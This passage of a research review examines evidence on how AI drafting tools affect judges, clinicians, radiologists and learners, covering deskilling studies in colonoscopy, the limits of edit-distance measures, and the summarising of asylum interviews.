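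The second measure used judgments the judges had submitted as coursework. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared judgments the same judge had written before and after the intervention and chose the better one. Only 259 judges submitted usable judgments. GPT-5-mini chose the later judgment in 42% of comparisons in the control group and about 59% among judges with JudgeGPT and training, but a test suited to such a small sample could not rule out chance.

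Two Pakistani lawyers checked some of these comparisons. Their pooled verdict matched GPT-5-mini's in 70.6% of cases, close to the 73.0% agreement between the two lawyers. This is reassuring about the grader in general, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini overrated judgments that a related model had helped to write. That is a concern because the résumé-screening experiments found that models tend to favour model-written text.

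A detector classified more of the text in trained judges' later judgments as AI-generated, about 8.5 percentage points above the control average of 15%. These judgments also cited about three fewer statutes and precedents than the control average of about seven. Both estimates are imprecise, but the drop in citations deserves a follow-up because a judgment can be better written while citing less law.

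### Would judgments that grew more alike show up?

Suppose ten judges used to give varied reasons for refusing bail, and all ten now give the reason JudgeGPT suggests. The average length, readability and quality of their judgments could stay the same or improve. GPT-5-mini's comparisons wouldn't reveal the change, because they compare each judge's work only with that judge's earlier work. The AI-text detector wouldn't reveal it reliably either, because a judge could put JudgeGPT's argument in her own words, or reach her own decision and ask JudgeGPT to polish the prose.

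Mehmood and colleagues' main analysis therefore can't show whether judgments converged on the model's wording or reasoning. Convergence is a realistic possibility, because in about a fifth of the prompts judges asked JudgeGPT for something close to the decision itself. They asked it to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. Training judges to use the tool shifted their prompts towards summarising and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions.

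The trial did collect much of the data that a test would need. Researchers could measure how similar judges' opinions are within each group, before and after the intervention, using cases of the same type. They could also compare the opinions with JudgeGPT's answers in the chat logs. The evidence would be limited, though, because the judgments come from a small minority of the judges and concern different cases.

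Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, so judgments wouldn't necessarily be worse for being more similar. But many judges could repeat the same mistake, and a higher court could then wrongly treat their agreement as independent support.

### Drafted replies in live clinics

In the early American pilots of drafted replies to patients, clinicians did not use most of the drafts. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians typically used between 12% and 36% of them. In one pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In another, clinicians used a fifth of the drafts and saved no measurable time, but reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload.

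*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports higher use at a Dutch university hospital, where 100 clinicians answered 919 messages between March and June 2024. For each message, they saw a GPT-4 draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of messages but kept a substantial part of its text in only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all messages.

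| | Started blank | Started from draft, kept little | Started from draft, kept more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Median time before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Median time writing | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Median total time | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Median length of the reply sent | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

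Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft retained a median of 86% of its words. They spent less time writing than clinicians who started from a blank reply, but more time before they began writing, so the total was about the same. Their replies were longer, which may have been better for patients, though patients were not asked for their views.

The hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, in order to comply with European rules on medical devices. This instruction probably made the drafts safer but less useful. Use varied between departments, from 21% of messages in oncology to all 27 messages in orthopaedics.

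*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar shift in how American doctors spent their time. In the summer of 2023, 52 primary care doctors in San Diego volunteered to receive drafts. The researchers randomly assigned them to start immediately or after three weeks, and also compared them with 70 other doctors. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (confidence interval 5.2 to 41.0) and reply length by 17.9%, with no detectable change in writing time.

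Among doctors who got drafts immediately, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31, which is enough for most people to read about 20 words. Two of the drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print are 103 and 160 words long. Doctors may have read some drafts properly only after they started editing, which the system counted as writing time. But many doctors probably skimmed or skipped the drafts.

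### How much would clinicians need to edit?

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used about 146,000 real exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural American health system. They trained models on most of these exchanges, then tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. The health system did not allow the models to answer live messages, so the study estimates how much clinicians would edit the drafts instead of observing their edits.

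For the estimate, a small language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without it. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition, and content found only in the draft counted as a deletion. By this measure, the best drafts would save clinicians only 25–26% of the editing. Drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the test, covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinician's reply.

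Seegmiller and colleagues found that even another clinician's reply, used as the draft, saved only 24%. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that a competent colleague's reply would need heavy editing, so an edit is weak evidence that the draft contained a mistake.

A more worrying difference is that three small open models, given no special instructions, asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. Some of the clinicians had guidance that listed such questions. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The draft said the drug might require a change in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be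 pregnant. After training that covered questions about symptoms, the small models asked them in 29% of drafts.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, guesses in Dartmouth's article that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the text. He and his colleagues estimated in the study that clinicians would still have to do about three-quarters of the editing. However, the Dutch clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft kept most of its words.

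These figures aren't directly comparable because one measures content and the other words, and the Dutch figure covers only drafts that clinicians liked enough to keep. Seegmiller also assumes that a clinician will edit until the draft says what she would have written alone. If she settles for a draft that seems acceptable, she will edit much less, and the patient will get a different reply. Doctors did this in Chen and colleagues' study of simulated messages.

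### What edit distance can't distinguish

*Edit distance* is the number of words or characters someone must add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Hospitals can calculate it automatically from the drafts and replies they already store. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is a common measure in studies of drafted replies. It is useful for estimating how much a doctor typed, but a bad measure of how carefully the doctor checked the draft.

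Suppose three doctors each receive 100 drafts, of which 10 contain a dangerous error. The first reads every draft and fixes all 10 errors, changing a tenth of the words in each of those drafts. The second sends all 100 without reading them. The third rewrites the greeting and sign-off of every draft, which make up a tenth of its words, and misses all 10 errors. The first doctor has changed 1% of the total text, the second 0% and the third 10%. A manager who judged them by edit distance would think the third doctor was the most careful and see almost no difference between the other two.

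Real replies have the same problem. In one of Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples, a patient asked about a higher dose of a drug that had helped her lose weight. The draft offered to write the prescription and recommended an appointment to discuss it. The physician kept most of the wording, including remarks about the Fourth of July, a billing problem and a trip to Thailand, but changed the medical decision by replacing the offer with a question about whether the dose was too strong.

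The result also depends on the formula used to measure shared words. The Dutch study used two, each giving a score from 0 to 1. For the 302 replies classed as keeping little of the draft, the median was 0.01 on one score and 0.58 on the other, so some of those clinicians may have kept more of the draft than the category suggests. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues acknowledge that neither score recognises synonyms or paraphrases.

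A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors catch errors in a model's drafts needs someone to judge the replies they send. A reviewer could read a random sample of patients' messages and the replies, without seeing the drafts, and note anything wrong or missing. The hospital could then check which of those faults were already in the drafts. Most studies count words instead, presumably because this kind of review takes clinicians' time.

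### When clinicians choose which drafts to use

Clinicians also don't decide at random when to use a draft. Suppose a clinic gets equal numbers of easy messages, which take 100 seconds to answer with or without a draft, and hard ones, which take 200 seconds either way. If clinicians use the draft for 80% of easy messages and 20% of hard ones, replies with a draft will average 120 seconds and replies without one 180. The drafts will seem to save a minute per message even though they save no time.

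The Dutch comparison could have this problem. If clinicians kept drafts mainly for easy messages, the similar total times may hide a slowdown. Clinicians who started with a blank page had also seen a draft on the screen, and any time they spent reading it counts towards their reply time. Every message in the study had a draft, so the study can't show how long replies took before the hospital introduced drafts.

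Tai-Seale and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting all the replies from doctors who had access to drafts, whether or not they used them. But such an average gives little information about the replies that the drafts influenced most.

The choice of cases also matters in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, by Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, probably the most encouraging field study of drafts. Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 12 hospitals, built its own model to draft X-ray reports from the images and basic clinical details. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used it for 11,980 X-rays. The researchers compared these with the same number of X-rays that the same radiologists had read just before they first used the model.

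Reports took 159.8 seconds on average with the model and 189.2 without it, a saving of 15.5%. Radiologists who never used the model showed no detectable change over the same period, so a general speed-up probably doesn't explain the saving. But radiologists chose when to open the draft. If they skipped it for difficult cases, the assisted X-rays would have been easier on average than the earlier ones. The researchers matched the two sets by radiologist and by whether the X-ray showed the chest, but couldn't match them by difficulty before the radiologist had read them.

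Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and detected no difference in clinical accuracy. Corrections to final reports were equally rare, with 17 among the assisted reports and 16 among the earlier ones. The radiologists who worked from the model's drafts also edited them, and their edits amounted to about 31% of the draft's word count for the typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays.

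This is better evidence on quality than word counts, but it could easily miss a rare harm. If drafts doubled the share of reports with a serious error from 1% to 2%, the review would on average find about four such reports in one half of the sample and eight in the other, a difference that could well be due to chance. Corrections also reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices.

### Why the field results look milder

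The field studies report shorter consultations and faster X-ray reports, while most of the planted-error experiments report doctors sending or accepting dangerous mistakes. The results differ partly because serious errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the experiments. Over eleven weeks, Northwestern's model drafted reports on 97,651 X-rays. In their final reports, radiologists identified 33 of these as showing an unexpected collapsed lung that called for an urgent message to the patient's care team. The software that searched the drafts for such cases missed nine because the drafts reported no significant collapse. Radiologists had called most of the nine small or uncertain. That is one miss in about 10,850 drafts, so the 11,980 reports in Huang and colleagues' speed comparison would be expected to include only about one.

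The rate covers a single condition and excludes cases that the radiologist also missed, so the rate for all serious omissions must be higher. Even so, field studies of this size will contain few errors. If 2% of the Dutch drafts contained a serious error and clinicians missed two-thirds of them, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, about three of the 227 replies that kept much of the draft would have been dangerous. The Dutch researchers did not check the replies for such errors.

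The outcomes are also too coarse to show this kind of harm. A consultation can be short because the report was helpful or because the specialist quickly accepted a wrong diagnosis. A case counts as resolved even if the judge adopted a bad argument. Rare errors and coarse outcomes are enough to explain why these studies found so little harm, whether or not people in real jobs check more carefully.

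Researchers could test for the harm directly, but the trial would have to be large. They would need about 130 wrong reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one wrong suggestions had in the Madrid consultations (57% against 40%). If 5% of reports were wrong, the trial would need more than 5,000 patients in total, about two and a half times as many as the PreA trial had.

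There is also reason to think that people really do resist bad drafts better at work than in experiments. At work they can ignore a draft that looks wrong, whereas participants in many experiments have to respond to every draft. The Dutch clinicians may have been ignoring such drafts when they chose a blank page for 42% of messages.

Accountability may also help, since doctors and judges answer for what they sign, but none of the field studies varied it. Paying people for accuracy helped in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks but not in Beck and colleagues' data checks, and neither payment is much like the threat of a lawsuit.

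The most plausible protection is that specialists see the patient themselves. A specialist who doubts a PreA report can ask the patient about it, and the patient might volunteer a symptom that the report left out, as the warfarin patient could do with her dark stools. But specialists spent about 76 fewer seconds with each patient who had used PreA alone, which left less time for such a symptom to come up.

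## Skill after the tool is taken away

When the clinic's drafting software is down, the doctor has to answer the warfarin patient on her own. She also needs some of the same skill on ordinary days to judge whether a draft is any good. To find out whether she still has it after a year of drafts, researchers have to test her without them. The best-known study of this kind is the before-and-after colonoscopy study mentioned earlier. Its tool was an image detector that marks possible growths on the screen, not a language model.

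### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people.

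*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI detector in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the detector on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors alternated between working with and without it. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the detector arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

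| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detector arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, detector off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, detector on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

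The last row of the table complicates that reading, because even with the detector on, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before they had it, though chance could explain this difference. Perhaps the doctors' own skill declined by more than the detector could make up for. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower both of the later rates.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their result could also change how we read the randomised trials in which detectors raised detection rates. If the doctors in those trials had become worse at working unaided, the comparison would overstate the detector's benefit. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had previously used it.

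### Objections to the study

The study had no group of doctors who went without the detector over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. But those figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. The centres could do more of these because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

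The suspension probably matters more because it changed who the patients were, as the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The later group had more men (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, and was slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for both but didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou considers differences between the patients a major concern.

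Zhou also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which record how long the doctor spent inspecting the bowel. If doctors had started withdrawing the camera faster, they might have found fewer adenomas even if they could still recognise them just as well.

Another objection, from Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, is that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, as the detection rate did, but this count varies so much between patients that chance could explain the difference. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed level at 0.06, but there were only about 90 of these in the whole comparison, and they tend to be larger, so a less attentive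 doctor would probably miss other adenomas first.

The fall was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, two-thirds of them seen by the five women. Doctors who have had an unusually good few months tend to do less well in the next few. This could explain why the fall was largest where detection had been highest, but not why the average for all 19 doctors fell.

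Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change on their own within a few months. But if 27 years of practice make a skill stable, a few months of part-time AI use should not erode it much either, which counts against their conclusion. A drop in attention or a change in the patients would be a less surprising explanation.

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors with a reliable detector may have put less effort into scanning for growths and more into exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each finding. This would cause harm only when the detector was off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call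 for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

Sánchez searched for direct evidence on skill retention and found only the Polish study, but researchers in Norway and Japan have run comparable studies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without a detector, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the lining) of 5 mm or more.

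| Doctors | Before the detector | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did detectably worse after losing the detector than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a small improvement to a fall of about 5 points, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The experienced doctors had also gained nothing from the detector, so they may never have relied on it. This measure also would not have shown a decline in their ability to find polyps under 5 mm.

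Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the detector on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once the tool is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this explanation comes partly from a member of the Polish study's team.

The Norwegian result is less informative about trainees. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, long enough for them to improve with ordinary practice. They might have improved more without the detector, but the study had no comparison group of trainees who worked without it. In addition, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

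Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese centre that had detectors in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without a detector, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the research team included developers of the detector. (It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, although the Polish study had none.)

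The Japanese patient groups may not have been comparable either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found more invasive cancers without the detector, and suggested that it distracts them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group reports 31 invasive cancers without the detector and 16 with it. They argue that the cancers, which averaged 20.6 mm, were too large for a detector to make much difference, so the groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. This is a reasonable defence of the detector, but it weakens confidence that the groups were well matched.

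Trainees in such studies sometimes do better after training with the detector. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures in the later work of doctors who had trained with one, but they studied only six doctors. The many randomised trials with trainees don't show how such training affects later performance without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reports that none of the trials it pooled tested the trainees afterwards without AI.

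### Pilots and accountants

A detection rate can't show which part of a doctor's skill has weakened, but aviation researchers have tested different parts of pilots' skill separately. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

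Margondai and colleagues consider this the best-established model of how automation affects skill, with manual skill holding up better than judgement. The difference may be less clear, because Budzyń and his co-authors, in their reply to the letters, cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which pilots' manual skills had also declined. Casner's experiment also had no earlier test of its pilots for comparison, so it shows where they were weak but not how much skill they had lost.

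*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an office equivalent at an accounting firm. The firm had used software to automate its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machines. When it dropped the software, it discovered that its staff could no longer do the work properly by themselves. Neither the staff nor their managers had noticed the problem while the software was running.

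The accounting case is closer to drafted replies than flying is, because the software produced finished work that people then passed on. However, the evidence relies on what people reported, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Any who joined later may never have learned to do the work by hand, as Bainbridge feared would happen with the second generation of plant operators. In a firm with normal staff turnover, it would be hard to tell whether people had forgotten the skill or never learned it.

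### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Experiments with language models are much shorter, but researchers can randomly assign who gets the tool. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments that took about 15 minutes each. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions to the fraction problems, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the same three problems alone.

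| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved (after AI / never had AI) | Final problems skipped (after AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone in the AI group who was bad at fractions could reach three by copying from GPT-5. This rule removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a pretest before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points, which is the better estimate for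 fractions.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, since participants knew there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13). Wrong answers account for at least the remaining 8, 3 and 6 points, although people who aren't trying hard also give more wrong answers.

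Participants' pay did not depend on their results. A doctor with a patient waiting has more reason to keep going than a participant paid a flat $3.40, so the experiments may overstate how readily professionals would give up.

The harm was concentrated among people who said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers. They made up 61% of the AI group in the second experiment and solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. This gap doesn't show that asking for hints protects people, because those who ask for hints may differ in other ways from those who ask for answers. People in the AI group who said they hadn't used GPT-5 at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the control group, which had no AI, so people who turn down help evidently differ from those who accept it.

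### Learning something new with help at hand

Most of Liu's participants already knew how to work with fractions. When people are still learning a skill, the tool may do the work they would have learned from.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this in maths lessons with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutor version and some with only their books and notes. The tutor version used hints prepared by teachers and avoided giving away the answer. Everyone then sat an exam without AI.

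The chat version raised practice scores by 48%, but its students scored 17% lower in the exam than the control group, who had never had AI. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, and its students did about as well in the exam as the control group. The tutor design therefore largely removed the harm, but its students showed no measurable gain when they worked alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would not have foreseen either exam result.

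Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers who had to complete tasks using a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz without AI straight afterwards, the assisted programmers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). The assistant hadn't made programmers significantly faster at the tasks.

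In both experiments, the lower scores reflect a failure to learn skills rather than a loss of existing ones. Bastani's exam came soon after practice, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz came the same day. Some evidence suggests that the difference can last. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that used 30 months of records from 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, with further losses in entrance exams. But the students chose when to start, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how their scores would have changed without AI.

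In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much people relied on help by charging for it. They asked 124 American graduates to order six objects according to a set of rules. During the middle 20 minutes, one group could buy help for 0.1 points (1.5 cents) a click, another could buy it for 0.18 points (2.7 cents), and a third had no help. Each click revealed the correct position of one object. The help came from a simulation that was always right, not from a language model.

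People clicked for help an average of 6.7 times when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. When they later worked without help, all three groups had improved on average. The number of objects placed correctly per minute had risen by 1.95 in the group that never had help, 1.66 in the expensive-help group and 1.32 in the cheap-help group. These differences are in the expected order, but the evidence for them is weak, and the difference between cheap help and no help is significant only by a lenient test (one-sided P < 0.10). Accuracy in the final puzzles was practically the same in all three groups, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 in the group that never had help.

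About 40% of the people who could buy help never did, which may have diluted the effect. Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent more of the middle phase thinking before they first asked for help. The number of requests made no detectable difference. If this relationship is causal, a clinic could let trainees ask for as many drafts as they like, provided they work on each message first. But the researchers did not assign thinking time at random, and people who enjoy puzzles would probably think longer and learn faster.

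Other experiments found no later harm. Trattner cites a study by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI improved people's results on a task that required a series of decisions, but had no detectable effect after it was taken away. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They hypothesize that language models might have a different effect, because a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate. Bastani's results with two versions of GPT-4 fit this hypothesis fairly well, since the version that left more of the reasoning to students did less harm.

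### Lost skill, missed practice or less effort

A low score after a tool is taken away can have at least three causes, which need different remedies. Someone who has lost a skill needs retraining, and someone who never learned it needs the original training. Someone who has stopped trying may recover within a day, or when given a better reason to try.

| Cause | What researchers would have to compare | Closest studies so far |
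|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Experienced people before and after they use the tool, alongside similar people who never get it | Budzyń and Pedersen, both without the second group |
| Failure to acquire skill | Learners with and without the tool, tested unaided after a delay | Bastani, and Shen and Tamkin, both with little or no delay |
| A short-lived drop in effort | The same people tested several times after the tool is gone, with high and low rewards for accuracy | Liu, with one immediate test and flat pay |

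Budzyń's comparison could have detected either deskilling or a drop in effort. A doctor used to a detector may scan less carefully on the days without it, even if she could find as many adenomas when she concentrated. Pedersen's design is better at detecting a lasting loss of skill, because the doctors had stopped using the detector altogether. But it would miss a drop in attention that disappeared within the first few weeks, because it averaged each doctor's results over the whole final phase.

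Liu's experiments can't detect deskilling in the usual sense, because 15 minutes of disuse is too short for people to forget fractions. They might have measured a drop in effort, or the practice that the control group gained by solving all the earlier problems alone. Researchers could separate these explanations by retesting the participants a week later. If the gap between the groups came from impatience after getting quick answers, it should have closed by then, but a gap caused by practice might remain.

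Wang and Baiocchi's formal skilling effect combines all three causes in one number. A hospital may not need to separate them if it only wants to know how its doctors will cope during an outage, but it does need to if it wants to choose between retraining its staff and reminding them to concentrate.

### What a reviewer needs to keep

Reviewing a draft and writing a reply take different abilities, which may fade at different rates. A doctor who can't recall the right dose of a drug may still notice that the dose in a draft is ten times too high. Recognising something is generally easier than recalling it, so her ability to catch false statements could outlast her ability to write a good reply from scratch.

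Omissions are different because, to notice that a draft fails to ask about the warfarin patient's dark stools, the doctor has to think of the question herself, as she would if she were writing the reply. If she loses the habit of working out what a reply should contain, she will probably start missing omissions well before she starts missing wrong doses. No study has tested this prediction directly, but Casner's pilots and Shen and Tamkin's programmers both had particular trouble finding faults, which suggests that this skill is not especially durable.

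Reviewing drafts gives a doctor few chances to learn from mistakes, though it might also be good practice. Suppose she reviews 40 draft replies a day, 2% of them contain a serious error, and she catches a third of those. She will catch about one error every four days and never hear about the rest unless a patient comes to harm. If she wrote the 40 replies herself, she would have to work out what the patient needs each time.

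The closest evidence on checking comes from a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, described by Trattner, in which participants discussed with an AI whether claims were true. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks, and their accuracy at the start of each session did not detectably improve. The study had no group that practised alone, so it is unclear whether the AI caused the decline or people got bored.

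People's confidence in their ability to check work is unlikely to be a good substitute for a test. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, during which the share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. By the last survey, respondents were still confident that their answers to difficult problems were right but had become less confident that they could prove it. Only 21 to 36 people took part each time, not always the same ones, and there was no control group, so the change may have nothing to do with AI. The accounting firm is a better warning, because its staff noticed no problem until the software was gone.

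A clinic could easily overlook the same problem. The reviewer in the earlier arithmetic corrects 35% of wrong drafts and spoils 1% of right ones. If her ability to correct errors fell by a fifth, as detection did in the Polish study, she would correct 28% of wrong drafts. The final error rate would rise from 7.4% to 8.1% with a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and from about 2.3% to 2.4% with one that is wrong 2% of the time. No clinic would notice the second increase. The loss would matter if the software failed, or if an update introduced a kind of error that she had never had to look for.

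Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same kind of sessions for trainees. A clinic that uses drafted replies could withhold the draft for a random tenth of messages. This would give doctors practice and show whether their unaided replies were getting worse, though it would not by itself show why. It is unknown whether a tenth is enough to preserve the skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they worked without the detector about half the time.

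To learn whether reviewing and writing decline separately, researchers would have to test both. They could give doctors drafts with planted errors, including omissions, and messages to answer from scratch. A randomly chosen half of the doctors would then use drafts for a year while the others waited, and both groups would take equivalent tests at the end. Researchers should score omissions separately from false statements, because an average of the two could hide the loss most dangerous to patients.

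## Case records: what drafts displace

Drafts can displace a clinic's safeguards even if the doctors keep all their skill. A doctor may stop reading a source in full, or the clinic may drop an independent human step, such as a nurse's reading of incoming messages. The clinic may also give up a specialised tool, such as a drug-interaction checker built and tested for that one job, because the model's drafts usually mention dangerous combinations.

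Experiments rarely capture displacement, because researchers decide which materials participants have. Most of the evidence comes from official evaluations, letters and disclosures about particular systems.

### A summary in place of an interview

The best-documented case is at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. Transcripts of caseworkers' interviews with applicants can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript for the person who decides the claim.

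The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers had an AI tool, and in the second, 45 did. Each pilot had a comparison group of 15. According to the caseworkers' own logs, those with the tool spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts. This was 32% less time, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The Home Office chose the participating offices because they were available, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

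Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This is plausible but not certain, because caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, and someone who already knows the outline of a long document can read it faster without skipping anything. The published evaluation doesn't report how much of each transcript caseworkers read.

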